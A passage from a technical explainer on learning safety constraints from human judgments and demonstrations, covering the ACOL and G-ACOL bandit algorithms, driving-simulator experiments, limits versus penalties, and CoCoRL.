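and the chosen Nₜ brings this down to 2⁻ᵗ. The intervals are therefore at most 1/2 wide after the first round, 1/4 after the second and 1/8 after the third. An option that lies further from the limit than this width cannot remain uncertain, since its interval would have to contain both its true value and zero. Each halving requires about four times as many evaluations, and *Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits* (2019) uses the same fourfold growth for the ordinary problem. Soare and colleagues explain the trade-off behind the length of a round: short rounds allow the plan to adapt often, but if a round is too short, the estimates are unlikely to be accurate enough to discard anything.

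Step 4 is necessary because an allocation consists of fractions, but people can only take a whole number of rides with each controller. A rounding procedure converts the fractions into whole numbers. If the round is long enough, rounding multiplies the variances by at most 1 + ε, where ε is the tolerance. *Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model* (2020) gives d²/ε as the minimum length for efficient procedures. With four features (d = 4) and ε = 1/5, this is 80 evaluations.

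In step 5, ACOL discards all readings from earlier rounds. The plan for round 2 depends on the readings from round 1, so pooling them would make the data adaptive and the narrow interval invalid. Discarding them loses some costly human judgments, but if each round is four times as long as the one before, all the earlier rounds together are less than a third as long as the last one.

Step 6 of the printed algorithm keeps options that tie with the best feasible one, but the paper's definition of the uncertain set excludes them. Excluding them is better because either of two tied feasible options would be a correct answer.

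### What ACOL guarantees

Lindner and colleagues prove that ACOL recommends the best feasible option with probability at least 1 − δ. The probability that every round succeeds is at least the product of 1 − δ²/t² over the rounds t. This product is at least sin(πδ)/(πδ), which is at least 1 − δ.

The choice of δₜ is stricter than necessary. For δ = 0.05, sin(πδ)/(πδ) is about 0.996, so the proof limits the error probability to about 0.4%, although the manufacturer accepts up to 5%.

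The theorem also limits the number of evaluations. Let C again be the smallest distance of any option from the limit, and let T be log₂(1/C), rounded up. After T rounds the intervals are narrow enough to classify every option, so ACOL needs at most T rounds. The total is at most

8 · log(|X|T²/δ²) · (1 + ε) · (H₁ + … + H_T) + T,

where Hₜ is the smallest achievable value, over all allocations, of the maximum of xᵀA_λ⁻¹x/(φᵀx)² over the options that are uncertain in round t. (The printed proof compares each round with distances that hold only at its end. With the distances that hold at its start, the constant 8 becomes 32.)

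Hₜ contains the same ratio as the complexity H in the lower bound, but takes the maximum over the uncertain options rather than only the relevant ones. In the first round every option is uncertain, so H₁ is the complexity of classifying all of them. Hₜ approaches H only as ACOL eliminates irrelevant options, which takes evaluations. Soare and colleagues also need these extra evaluations in the ordinary problem and consider them probably unavoidable.

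However, it may be possible to use fewer evaluations. *Optimal Best-arm Identification in Linear Bandits* presents an algorithm that matches the lower bound on evaluations for the ordinary problem, so the gap between ACOL and the lower bound for CBAI may be due to ACOL rather than the problem itself.

### The three options, round by round

The three-option problem shows how ACOL behaves. We assume that δ = 0.05, the noise has variance 1 and every estimate equals the true value. The options are independent and the fractions divide almost evenly, so we can ignore rounding and set ε to zero.

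In round 1, all three options are uncertain. The best allocation gives each a third of the evaluations, so ρ₁ = 3. The error allowance is δ₁ = 0.0025, and the round takes

32 × log(3/0.0025) × 3 ≈ 681 evaluations.

In round 2, only options 2 and 3 remain, so each gets half of the evaluations and ρ₂ = 2. The error allowance falls to δ₂ = 0.000625, and the round takes

128 × log(3/0.000625) × 2 ≈ 2,170 evaluations.

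| | Evaluations per uncertain option | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 227 | 0.75 to 1.25 | −0.45 to 0.05 | −0.30 to 0.20 |
| After round 2 | 1,085 | already ruled out | −0.325 to −0.075 | −0.175 to 0.075 |

After round 1, the interval for option 1 lies entirely above zero, which rules out that option. The other two intervals still contain zero. After round 2, ACOL classifies option 2 as feasible. The interval for option 3 still contains zero, but its reward of 3 is lower than option 2's reward of 4, so ACOL drops it without determining whether it is feasible. The uncertain set is then empty, and ACOL recommends option 2 after about 2,851 evaluations.

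The theorem's formula gives about 70,000 for this problem, even with the constant 8. The proof accounts for the 0.05 distance between option 3 and the limit, which ACOL did not need to resolve.

### Why it takes 2,851 evaluations and not 110

The lower bound for this problem is about 110 evaluations, 26 times fewer than ACOL used. Nearly half of ACOL's total, 1,312 evaluations, went to option 3, which needs none. This became clear only once ACOL had shown that option 2 was feasible. Because every option gets an equal share of the first round, option 1 received 227 evaluations, although the bound assigns it only about 4.

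The remaining 1,312 evaluations went to option 2, for which the bound requires about 106. ACOL discarded the 227 readings from round 1 and could stop only at the end of round 2, when the interval extended 0.125 to either side of the estimate, though 0.2 would have been enough. This extra precision multiplies the number of evaluations by (0.2/0.125)², or 2.56. The number is multiplied by another 4 because the intervals have to hold for every option and every round and use the strict allowance δₜ, so log(4,800) = 8.48 replaces the 2.12 in the bound.

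Setting δₜ to 6δ/(π²t²) would easily avoid some of this. The allowances for all rounds would then add up to exactly δ, so the guarantee would still hold. ACOL would need about 1,972 evaluations for this problem, 31% fewer.

Irrelevant options can add many more evaluations than this. Suppose the problem contained a hundred copies of option 3, each with its own feature. The lower bound would still be 110, but ACOL would need about 190,000 evaluations because it would test all hundred until option 2 had passed. MaxRew-U would not evaluate any of them. This extreme case arises only when the irrelevant options are close to the limit and share no features. ACOL can eliminate options far from the limit in the first round or two. When options share features, ρₜ cannot exceed d, which is 4 for the manufacturer, however many controllers are on the list.

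### One evaluation at a time

Because ACOL works in rounds, the manufacturer has to commit to thousands of rides at once, cannot stop mid-round, and throws away earlier verdicts. To avoid these problems, Lindner and colleagues propose a greedy version, G-ACOL, that chooses one ride at a time. It evaluates the uncertain option with the largest standard error s(x), updates the estimate using all the verdicts so far, removes options on the same three grounds, and repeats until the uncertain set is empty.

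G-ACOL adjusts its choices after every answer, so it needs the wide interval. This interval holds after every evaluation, so G-ACOL can check after each ride whether it is finished. It is still guaranteed to return a correct answer with probability at least 1 − δ, but it lacks ACOL's guarantee on the number of evaluations, because the factor √d in the interval can multiply that number by about d.

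The wider interval is not necessarily a disadvantage with only three features. Under the same settings as for MaxRew-U, G-ACOL evaluates the three options in turn and rules out option 1 after 34 evaluations of it. It then alternates between options 2 and 3 until option 2 passes. G-ACOL uses about 2,330 evaluations in total, somewhat fewer than ACOL, because it keeps all its data and stops as soon as it can. With more features, ACOL does better, and it needed fewer evaluations than G-ACOL in the experiments of Lindner and colleagues when both used the intervals from the theory.

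G-ACOL is also less flexible than ACOL because it evaluates only uncertain options. In the hundred-controller example, it could not evaluate the informative extremes after ruling them out.

### Tuned intervals

The interval is often far wider than the actual errors, so Lindner and colleagues also test "tuned" versions of G-ACOL and other rules, which replace the theoretical multiplier with a number chosen by trial. In their synthetic experiments, using a half-width of 0.5 · s(x) reduced the number of evaluations by orders of magnitude, and the answers were still correct.

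Tuning the interval removes the proof that the recommendation is correct, or even feasible, with probability 1 − δ. Yet the tuned intervals in these experiments were still fairly wide. The paper's intervals assume noise with a standard deviation of 1, but in the synthetic experiments it is 0.05, so a half-width of 0.5 · s(x) amounts to ten true standard errors. With a fixed plan, about 3.3 would be enough for eleven options, the number in one of the test problems. Much of the gain from tuning may come from using a multiplier closer to the real noise level, which the formula given by Soare and colleagues already includes as σ.

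This also means a manufacturer cannot copy the number. Yes-or-no verdicts near the limit have a standard deviation close to 1, so the same setting would give intervals that extend half a standard error on either side of the estimate. Even under a fixed plan, such an interval misses the true value about 62% of the time. To choose a safer number by trial, the manufacturer would need problems with known answers, such as simulated passengers, and would need to assume that real passengers behave similarly.

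Picking an option at random from the uncertain set takes less computation than comparing standard errors. With the wide interval, this still gives a correct answer with the required probability, but it may take more evaluations.

### Stopping at any time

G-ACOL suits a manufacturer with a fixed budget because it works one ride at a time, so the manufacturer can stop after any ride. If they stop early, the recommendation is no longer guaranteed to be the best option. With the wide interval, any recommendation is still feasible with probability at least 1 − δ, but tuned intervals don't guarantee this.

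Stopping early is most useful when a comfortably feasible option can be shown to be feasible long before the best one. The three-option problem has no such option. A manufacturer that ran out of money after 2,000 of the 2,330 evaluations would have ruled out option 1 but not yet shown that either of the others was feasible, so it would have nothing to recommend.

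## Tests on synthetic problems and in a driving simulator

Lindner and colleagues tested ACOL, G-ACOL and several simpler rules on three kinds of synthetic problem and in a driving simulator. They wrote the hidden constraint for every test, so they knew the right answer and could count how many evaluations each method took to reach it.

The tests also included an oracle, which is given φ and evaluates options in the ideal proportions from the lower bound, to show how many evaluations a better choice of options could still save.

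### Two options near the limit

The first problem has d features and d + 1 options. Each of the first d − 1 options has a 1 in its own feature and zeros elsewhere. The other two are nonzero only in the last feature, with values 1 − ε and 1 + ε. An option's reward and its constraint value both equal its last feature, and the threshold is 1. The right answer is therefore the option at 1 − ε. The option at 1 + ε has a higher reward but is just over the threshold, and the rest are feasible but have no reward.

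Lindner and colleagues first varied ε with the number of features fixed at ten, then varied the number of features with ε fixed at 0.05. Every method found the right answer in every setting. In all of them, ACOL needed fewer evaluations than uniform choice and G-allocation, and came close to the oracle's number. In rare cases it needed fewer than the oracle, which they attribute to slightly different round lengths.

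Extra features slow down uniform choice and G-allocation, because both keep evaluating options that don't matter. ACOL drops those options early. Lindner and colleagues report that the number of evaluations it needs does not grow with the number of features. The formula for its round lengths implies some growth, though, because the first round still has to cover all the options. If the threshold is known and every estimate equals the true value, the formula gives about 32,000 evaluations for ten features and 45,000 for forty. G-allocation would need roughly four times as many for forty features as for ten.

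These counts are very large for such a simple problem. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the two close options are also 0.05 from the limit, so the lower bound is only about 4 evaluations. ACOL's formula assumes a standard deviation of 1, which multiplies the count by 400, and its other margins multiply it again by about 19. The test is a fair comparison of ways to choose options, but the absolute counts are a poor guide to how many evaluations a manufacturer would need.

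The tuned intervals remove most of this excess. Lindner and colleagues chose the half-width of 0.5 · s(x) after a little trial and error on this problem, using a rule that always evaluates the most uncertain of all the options. They kept this setting for the other synthetic tests. With it, about 100 evaluations of the option at 1 + ε reduce that option's half-width to 0.05. The tuned methods made no errors, and G-ACOL was the most efficient of those in the main comparison.

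The results are medians over 30 random seeds. Thirty runs without an error are weak evidence by themselves, since they are compatible at 95% confidence with a true error rate of up to 9.5%, and δ allows only 5%. There is little reason to worry here, because even after tuning the half-width is ten true standard errors.

### Random options on a sphere

For the second problem, Lindner and colleagues drew n options and the reward weights at random from the unit sphere in d dimensions. They found the two closest options, xᵢ and xⱼ, and set φ = xᵢ − xⱼ. Because both options have length 1, their constraint values are 1 − xᵢᵀxⱼ and −(1 − xᵢᵀxⱼ), so the limit runs halfway between them. They varied n with d fixed at 30, and d with n fixed at 30. Each seed produced a new set of options, so the counts varied much more from run to run than in the first problem.

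ACOL was again the most efficient of the methods with a guarantee. Among the tuned methods, however, the reward-greedy rule MaxRew-U needed fewer evaluations than G-ACOL.

The geometry probably explains this. By symmetry, about half of the random options are feasible, so the best feasible option ranks second by reward on average. Usually only about two options matter, and MaxRew-U evaluates those first. Ignoring the rest loses very little, because thirty random directions in thirty dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so evaluating one option reveals little about the others. G-ACOL instead evaluates the uncertain option with the largest standard error, which is usually one with a low reward.

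MaxRew-U did not keep this advantage in the other tests, where G-ACOL was always as good or better. Lindner and colleagues describe the greedy rule as a possible alternative when nobody needs a guarantee. A manufacturer with a few dozen very different controllers, many of them acceptable, could reasonably test the fastest first.

### Rules that try only feasible options

The third problem compares G-ACOL with rules adapted from research on safe trials. It has ten options, equally spaced from 0 to 1. An option's position is both its reward and its constraint value, and the threshold is 0.25, so the best feasible option is the third, at 2/9. Lindner and colleagues chose this layout because the feasible options form an unbroken block, which makes it possible for MaxRew-F to finish.

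MaxRew-F finished, but G-ACOL needed far fewer evaluations. Once MaxRew-F has found a feasible option, it never tries anything above 2/9. If the only unknown is a single weight, the information in a reading grows with the square of the option's position, so a reading at 1 gives about as much information as 20 readings at 2/9. MaxRew-F needs more evaluations because it keeps every trial safe, which a manufacturer testing in a simulator does not have to do.

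G-ACOL also beat MaxRew-U on this problem. Lindner and colleagues attribute this to MaxRew-U choosing high-reward options over more informative ones, but that explanation does not fit the problem as they describe it. With one feature, the uncertain option with the highest reward also has the largest standard error, so the two rules would always make the same choice. Perhaps the experiment treated the threshold as a second unknown weight. Trying options at both ends of the range would then be more informative than repeatedly trying the top one.

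### A drive of twenty steps

The driving simulator comes from a 2017 paper by Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues, who built it to learn reward functions from people's preferences. Lindner and colleagues changed it so that the reward is a simple, known goal and the preferences form a constraint.

The simulated world is a three-lane highway. The car is a single moving point with a position, a heading and a speed, and a second car follows a fixed path. Nothing in the simulation is random, so each controller is a list of commands written in advance, with one steering command and one acceleration command for each of 20 time steps.

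Lindner and colleagues searched for good lists of commands with the cross-entropy method, which draws many lists at random, keeps the best few, draws new ones that resemble them, and repeats. The learner's task is to pick one of the controllers computed this way.

Eight features describe what the car does at each step, and the ninth is a constant 1. The learner is not given the weights in the last column.

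| Feature | Value at each step | Hidden weight in φ |
|---|---|---|
| Target speed | −(speed − 0.4)² | 0 |
| Target location | −(distance from the centre of the right lane)² | 0 |
| Off the street | 1 if off the street, otherwise 0 | 0.3 |
| Out of lane | near 0 at a lane's centre, near 1 elsewhere | 0.05 |
| Not aligned with the street | 0 when parallel to it, 1 when at right angles | 0.02 |
| Driving backwards | 1 if the speed is below 0 | 0.5 |
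| Speeding | 1 if the speed is above 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Close to another car | up to 1.35, falling quickly with distance | 0.8 |

In the base scenario, the reward is the first feature, so the car should drive at a speed of 0.4. In the second, the reward is the second feature, and the car should pull over to the right. In the third, the car should again keep its speed, but three vehicles block the road. All three scenarios have the same constraint, which also allowed Lindner and colleagues to compare it with a penalty on the reward (see the next section).

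The constraint value adds up over the drive and must not exceed 1. A controller can leave the street for three steps, which adds 0.9, but not for four. Two steps in reverse add exactly 1 and are allowed. A single step very close to another car adds about 0.8, so a drive with one near miss passes if the car does almost nothing else wrong. The experimenters chose these weights themselves, and many passengers would not find such a drive acceptable.

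### Where the verdicts came from

No passengers took part in the experiment that Lindner and colleagues describe. A formula supplied the answers, using the hidden weights in the table.

It is the yes-or-no model from the first section, with the features scaled so that every constraint value, measured from the limit, lies between −1 and 1. In the main text of the paper, the values instead lie between 0 and 1 and are used directly as probabilities. In their conference slides, Lindner and colleagues describe the yes-or-no answers as observations of whether a drive is feasible, which makes them sound more reliable than they are. For example, a drive with a scaled value of −0.1 is feasible, but the answer is wrong 45% of the time.

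The scaling can make the problem much harder. Suppose the worst controller on the list has a constraint value of 6, which is 5 above the limit. To include it, the experimenters must divide every distance from the limit by 5. A controller that leaves the street for three steps and otherwise drives perfectly is 0.1 inside the limit before scaling and 0.02 inside it afterwards, so 49% of the answers go against it. By the lower bound, establishing that this controller is feasible takes at least 4.24/0.02², or about 10,600, answers. Without the worst controller, a much smaller scaling factor might be enough, and the minimum number of answers would fall with the square of that factor.

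Real people's answers about a slightly careless drive would not move closer to 50/50 because a much worse drive was added to the list. Part of the difficulty of learning in this simulator therefore comes from how the answers are generated, so a study with passengers could turn out easier. It could also turn out harder, because the simulated answers are independent and follow exactly the linear model that ACOL assumes. The experiment does not test what happens when passengers judge drives by some other rule or when one passenger objects to everything.

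Neither the paper nor Lindner's dissertation gives the number of controllers, which would help a reader judge the result. 100,000 evaluations are 5,000 per controller if there are twenty controllers, but only 50 if there are two thousand. The number of evaluations ACOL makes depends only weakly on the number of controllers. If the geometry is otherwise the same, its first round is about 55% longer for a thousand controllers than for ten.

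### A hundred thousand evaluations or a thousand

ACOL needed about 100,000 evaluations to find the right controller in the base scenario, the fewest of any method with a guarantee. Lindner's chart of those methods has a scale that runs to six million, so choosing the options well saved many evaluations. Results were similar in the other two scenarios.

With tuned intervals, the count fell to about 1,000. For this test, Lindner and colleagues tried multipliers for s(x) that included values around 5 and 10, well above the 0.5 used in the synthetic tests. Larger multipliers make sense here because yes-or-no answers near the limit are about twenty times as noisy as the synthetic readings. The runs all returned the right controller only when the multiplier was above a certain value.

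The experimenters could find that point because they knew which controller was right, but a manufacturer would not know this. If the intervals are too narrow, the algorithm stops early and returns a controller, just as it would on an easy problem, and the output gives no sign of the mistake.

If a person needs one minute to watch a drive and judge it, the two counts work out as follows.

| | Evaluations | Time at one minute each | Share of each of 40 volunteers |
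|---|---|---|---|
| ACOL, with its guarantee | about 100,000 | 1,667 hours | 2,500 drives, or about 42 hours |
| Tuned intervals, no guarantee | about 1,000 | 17 hours | 25 drives, or 25 minutes |

The work in the first row would take each of forty people a full working week to choose one controller for a twenty-step drive, while the work in the second would take no more than an afternoon.

This is an awkward result for a method meant to need few evaluations. The version that people could actually use lacks the proof, which covers only a version that needs too many evaluations to be practical with people. ACOL has a real advantage over its rivals, but 100,000 judgments, like six million, are more than a manufacturer could collect.

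Small improvements to the algorithm would not change this. A better split of the error allowance between rounds saved 31% in the three-option example, but the same saving here would still leave about 1,150 hours. Larger savings would require a less demanding goal or more information from each answer. A manufacturer could accept a controller that is nearly the best, as Camilleri and colleagues do, and avoid having to settle the cases closest to the limit. It could also ask passengers for ratings more informative than yes or no, if those ratings are consistent enough.

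The tuned version may still be worth using as a first stage. A manufacturer could use 1,000 judgments to find a candidate controller and then test that controller separately with new passengers. If the controller is comfortably inside the limit, the second test needs few answers. For a scaled distance of 0.3, about 44 more are enough to put the limit two standard errors away. This test checks only whether the controller is feasible, not whether it is the best, but feasibility matters more for a safety constraint.

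### Work since 2022

The Learning and Adaptive Systems Group at ETH Zurich has published the code for these experiments. It seems that nobody has independently replicated them or applied ACOL to real people's judgments, though it is hard to be sure.

Later theoretical work has mostly moved to related problems. *Learning to Explore with Lagrangians for Bandits under Unknown Linear Constraints* cites the 2022 paper as a special case of its own setting. Cai and Kandasamy ran their algorithm on synthetic problems and on drug discovery data, where it beat all the methods they compared it with. But the laboratory in their problem has to measure the reward as well as the constraints, so we can infer little from this result about how ACOL would do with passengers.

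Lindner says the central gap between his dissertation and real applications is the lack of extended studies with humans. He adds that focusing on algorithms risks neglecting the human side, since practitioners find that feedback quality is crucial to whether such methods work.

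## Preferences as limits compared with preferences as penalties

Suppose the manufacturer has finished its evaluations and knows the constraint weights φ. It can store the passengers' preferences as a limit and choose the controller with the highest reward among those with φᵀx ≤ τ. Or it can turn them into a penalty and choose the controller with the highest value of

θᵀx − w · φᵀx,

where w is the penalty weight. A penalty is convenient because it leaves a single score to maximise, which any standard reinforcement learning program can do. Lindner and colleagues argue that the limit is more robust. In their view it still produces good driving when the goal or the surroundings change, while the penalty weight often has to be set again.

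Both formats use the same φ and differ in one number, τ for the limit and w for the penalty. Yes-or-no verdicts give information about τ but not w. To learn w, the manufacturer would have to ask passengers how many extra minutes of travel they would accept to avoid a close pass, which is harder to answer than whether a ride was acceptable.

### Three driving scenarios

Lindner and colleagues compared the two formats in the three scenarios of their driving simulator. They used the true φ for both, so the comparison tests how to store preferences, not how to learn them.

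A suitable penalty weight gives acceptable driving in the base scenario. With the same weight, the controller fails to pull over in the second scenario because the penalty is too strong for the new goal. In the third scenario, where the road is blocked, it tries to drive through the other vehicles because the reward for keeping its speed outweighs the penalty.

The same weight is therefore too high for one change and too low for the other. Without any adjustment, the controller with a limit pulls over safely in the second scenario and stops before the blockage in the third.

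Lindner and colleagues varied the penalty weight w in three scenarios and recorded each controller's reward and constraint value. The weight that gave the best feasible controller, meaning one with a constraint value below 1, was different in each scenario. In all three, even the smallest weight that gave a feasible controller gave a lower reward than treating the preferences as a limit.

The experiment doesn't establish why the penalty lost reward even at its best weight. The experimenters may have tried weights that were too far apart, or their random search for controllers may have missed better ones. The example of options A, B and C below illustrates a deeper reason. Three scenarios designed by the experimenters can show that the problem exists but not how often it would occur on real roads.

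### A penalty weight is an exchange rate

The weight w sets how much reward the controller should give up to lower the constraint value by one unit. The right value of w depends on what the reward measures. If the manufacturer counts travel time in seconds instead of minutes, every reward becomes 60 times as large, and w has to grow by the same factor, while the limit stays the same. Replacing "keep your speed" with "pull over" also changes what the reward measures, but nobody knows by what factor to adjust w.

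The right penalty weight w also depends on how much reward the car loses by behaving well. For example, in invented drives in the simulator, two steps very close to another car add about 1.6 to the constraint value. On an open road, suppose the car can avoid them by changing lanes, which loses 0.1 of reward. The controller will then change lanes if w is above 0.1/1.6, or about 0.06. On a blocked road, the car has to stop to avoid them. A stationary car loses 0.16 of reward per step, or 1.92 over twelve steps, so stopping scores higher only if w is above 1.92/1.6 = 1.2. With a weight of 0.5, the controller would avoid near misses on the open road but drive through the blockage.

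A much larger weight would fix this but could prevent the car from pulling over. To reach the right lane, the car has to spend a few steps between lanes, each of which adds 0.05 to the constraint value. With a limit of 1, these steps don't reduce the car's reward as long as the total stays within the limit. With a heavy penalty, they may reduce it by more than the car gains by pulling over.

### An option that no weight selects

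A designer could accept all this and tune w for every new situation. Sometimes, however, no weight gives the right answer. Suppose the limit is 1 and there are three options:

- A has reward 10 and constraint value 1.2.
- B has reward 6 and constraint value 0.9.
- C has reward 3 and constraint value 0.1.

A is infeasible, so B is the best feasible option. The table gives each option's penalised score for several weights.

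| Penalty weight w | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Selected option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 3 | A |
| 3 | 6.4 | 3.3 | 2.7 | A |
| 6 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 2.4 | A |
| 7 | 1.6 | −0.3 | 2.3 | C |
| 14 | −6.8 | −6.6 | 1.6 | C |

B scores higher than C only if 6 − 0.9w > 3 − 0.1w, or w < 3.75. It scores higher than A only if w is above 4/0.3, or about 13.3, so no weight makes B the best option. A scores highest when w is below 7/1.1, or about 6.4, and C scores highest above that. As w increases, the designer would see the controller switch from an unacceptable option to a needlessly cautious one, and might conclude that nothing better exists.

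On a graph of reward against constraint value, the line from C to A passes through a reward of about 8.1 at B's constraint value of 0.9. B lies below this line, and a penalty can select only options on or above every such line.

If B had a reward of 9 instead of 6, it would lie above the line, and any weight w between about 3.3 and 7.5 would select it. But to find such a weight by tuning, the designer has to check whether the selected option is feasible, which requires either knowing the limit or asking people again. A designer who already knows φ and τ can apply the limit directly.

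### Choosing at random between options

The gap also disappears if the manufacturer may choose at random and the limit applies only to the average. Suppose it uses A for 9/11 of drives and C for the rest. The average constraint value is then exactly 1, and the average reward is 8.7, above B's 6. The corresponding weight is 6.4, at which A and C score equally.

Some algorithms find this mixture automatically. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses one for constrained problems. The algorithm starts with w = 0 and repeatedly finds the best controller for the penalised reward, then raises w in proportion to the amount by which that controller exceeds the limit or lowers it in proportion to any slack. In our example, each use of A exceeds the limit by 0.2 and each use of C leaves slack of 0.9. In the long run, the algorithm therefore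 selects A nine times for every two times it selects C, and it never selects B. Its final output is a random choice among all the controllers it has found.

This mixture is a solution only if the limit applies to an average, such as a fleet's average fuel use. It would not suit a limit on passengers' discomfort, because 82% of drives would exceed the limit, and meeting it on average would not help the passengers on those drives. The constrained best-arm problem requires a single feasible option, which rules out such mixtures.

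Even where mixtures are allowed, the penalty alone does not identify the right one. At a weight of 6.4, A, C and every mixture of the two have the same score, so a program that maximises the score could return A every time.

### Inferring limits from safe drives

The manufacturer may also have recordings of people driving, which cost less than new evaluations. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents CoCoRL (Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning), an algorithm that infers limits from such recordings. The recorded drives must be safe, but the algorithm does not need information about each driver's goal. One driver may have wanted to turn left and another to arrive quickly, as long as both respected the same limits.

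The setting is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a model of step-by-step decisions in which the goal is to maximise the expected total reward while keeping certain expected total costs under their limits. Each cost is a weighted sum of known features. CoCoRL summarises each driver by a vector f of the expected total of each feature over a drive, with later steps counting less.

Suppose two drivers with vectors f₁ and f₂ both respect a limit τ. For any share λ between 0 and 1,

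φᵀ(λf₁ + (1 − λ)f₂) = λφᵀf₁ + (1 − λ)φᵀf₂ ≤ τ.

Any controller whose feature vector is a weighted average of the two is therefore also safe. This holds for every φ the drivers respect and for any number of limits at once. CoCoRL uses the set of all weighted averages of the drivers' vectors, called the convex hull, as the safe set.

For example, suppose three safe drivers' hard brakings and close passes per trip are (4, 0), (0, 3) and (0, 0). The safe set is the triangle with these points as corners. A controller with 2 hard brakings and 1 close pass lies inside it, so it must be safe, even though the manufacturer has never learned φ or asked anyone to judge the controller. A controller with 3 hard brakings and 1 close pass lies just outside. With the weights 0.1 and 0.2 from the first section, its constraint value would be 0.5, well below the limit of 1, but CoCoRL cannot infer this from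 the three drivers, so it rejects the controller.

Lindner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no set larger than the hull is guaranteed to be safe. For every controller outside the hull, there are limits that all the demonstrations satisfy but the controller breaks.

The hull has flat faces, so a list of linear inequalities describes it exactly. The manufacturer can use these inequalities as limits for any new goal and solve the resulting problem with a standard CMDP solver.

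### How many demonstrations this takes

The safety guarantee requires only that the demonstrations are safe. For the chosen controller to be the best one, the drivers must also drive optimally or nearly optimally for their own goals, and those goals must come from the same distribution as the new goal. The proof also assumes linear rewards. Under these conditions, the expected loss of reward approaches zero as the number of drivers grows.

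The number of demonstrations required depends on how many corners the true safe set has. With sixteen corners and perfectly optimal drivers, the bound requires about 1,840 demonstrations to find a best controller with 95% probability.

All of this assumes that CoCoRL is given each driver's exact expected features. If it has to estimate them from recordings, a controller in the estimated safe set may exceed a limit by a small tolerance. With 200 drivers, four features, four limits, a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 1% of the largest possible cost, the published formula requires about 19,000 drives from each driver for 95% confidence. The proof omits a square in a standard inequality, and correcting this raises the number to about 48,000. These are worst-case figures, but they mean that a few trips per driver give no useful guarantee.

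### Why not infer a penalty from the same drives?

Inverse reinforcement learning, the usual way to learn from demonstrations, searches for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal. To learn a shared penalty, one could split each driver's inferred reward into a personal part and a part common to all drivers.

Lindner and colleagues prove that such a common part may not exist, even if the personal rewards are known. In their example, there are two actions, and the limits allow each at most half of the time, so the only feasible behaviour is to choose between them by tossing a coin. This is optimal only if both actions have the same total reward after the penalty. If one driver's goal gives both actions the same reward, their penalties must be equal. If another driver's goal gives the second action one extra point, its penalty must be exactly one point larger, so no single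 penalty works for both drivers.

Kim and colleagues point out that this result does not apply to their method, because the method scales the learned constraint differently for each task. This supports the argument for limits, since the constraint, not its weight, carries over between tasks.

### From left and right turns to driving straight on

CoCoRL's driving tests use a simulated four-way intersection. The car may exceed the speed limit in at most 20% of steps, be too close to another car in 20%, collide in 5% and be off the road in 10%. The demonstrations come from simulated drivers, each a controller optimised for a different goal under these limits.

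Lindner and colleagues tested the learned limits on the original tasks, with a new goal, and in new surroundings. For the new goal, the demonstrations showed only left and right turns, while the test rewarded driving straight on. For the new surroundings, the demonstrations were among defensive drivers and the test was among aggressive ones, who keep smaller distances.

CoCoRL returned safe controllers in all three settings, and they also achieved high rewards with about 200 demonstrations. The controllers from inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes but broke limits that conflicted with the goal, such as those on speed and distance to other cars. Their violations became much more frequent with the new goal. Lindner and colleagues think this happened because the learned penalty was no longer the right size, which would be the same failure as in the 2022 scenarios.

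They also compared CoCoRL with an idealised form of imitation, which stores the demonstrated controllers and picks the one with the highest reward for the new goal. On the original tasks, imitation did better than CoCoRL because it did not have to search for a controller. It did much worse at driving straight on, which no driver had demonstrated, and it became unsafe among aggressive drivers.

CoCoRL's success with the new goal depends largely on someone deciding in advance which features might matter for safety. The simulator records nine features, including whether the car finished a left turn, a right turn or a straight crossing. The experimenters inferred limits from only the four that describe speeding, closeness, collisions and leaving the road. If they had included the others, every demonstration would have had a zero for crossing straight, so the hull would have excluded every controller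 that did it. Lindner and colleagues note that CoCoRL also works with all the features but then needs more, and more varied, demonstrations.

The results come from five random seeds. Results were similar in a test with 100 seeds on grids of 100 cells, where the limits restrict how often the learner may visit certain cells. CoCoRL remained safe with new goals and different movement rules, while none of the methods based on inverse reinforcement learning was safe.

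### Learning from several tasks at once

Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL makes the learner repeat earlier behaviour, so it may do very badly on a new task. This is true if the features record every action in every situation, because the hull then contains only mixtures of what the drivers did. If the features are few and broad, very different drives can have the same feature vector, which is how CoCoRL could drive straight on after being trained only on turns.

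Their own method requires the reward of each demonstrated task, as well as a set of candidate constraints that contains the true one. It alternates between two steps:

1. Find the controller with the highest reward that respects the current constraint.
2. Choose a new constraint that penalises the controllers found so far as much as possible compared with the demonstrations.

If an expert passed up a behaviour with a higher reward, that behaviour is probably forbidden. For example, if no driver takes a short cut through a park that would save five minutes, there is probably a rule against it.

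Inferring constraints from demonstrations of a single task can go badly wrong, because the method may forbid everything the expert didn't do. Someone who only drives to work never visits most of the city, even though they're allowed to. Demonstrations of many tasks cover more of what is allowed.

Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could pass through the walls but incurred a penalty for doing so, and the learner had to infer where the walls were. The learner inferred false walls when it used demonstrations from only one task, and these would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning a constraint from each task separately and combining the ten results also failed. When the learner used all ten sets of demonstrations together, it recovered most of the maze and matched the experts in reward and violations. The reported scores are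 averages over the same ten tasks, so they do not directly test whether the limits transfer to a new task.

There is a theoretical guarantee that, once the learner has seen enough tasks from some distribution, its average reward and average violations on new tasks from that distribution will be nearly as good as the experts' or better. The learner could still commit a serious violation on one task, because the guarantee covers only averages. Identifying the constraint exactly would require one suitable expert for every combination of situation and action, or 500 experts for a grid with 100 cells and five actions. Kim and colleagues consider exact identification too strong a goal, since a learner needs accurate limits only in situations it is likely to encounter in its tasks.

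### Judging steps instead of whole drives

A limit on a whole drive can also be a poor guide during the drive. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, criticise an earlier method that estimates the probability that each step belongs to the demonstrated behaviour and multiplies these probabilities. If each of twenty steps has a probability of 0.9, the whole drive gets 0.12. A single unfamiliar step can make an entire drive count as unsafe, so the controller becomes very cautious and has no incentive to return to safety after a mistake. The method can also be too permissive, because a high enough reward can make a drive with several doubtful steps look attractive.

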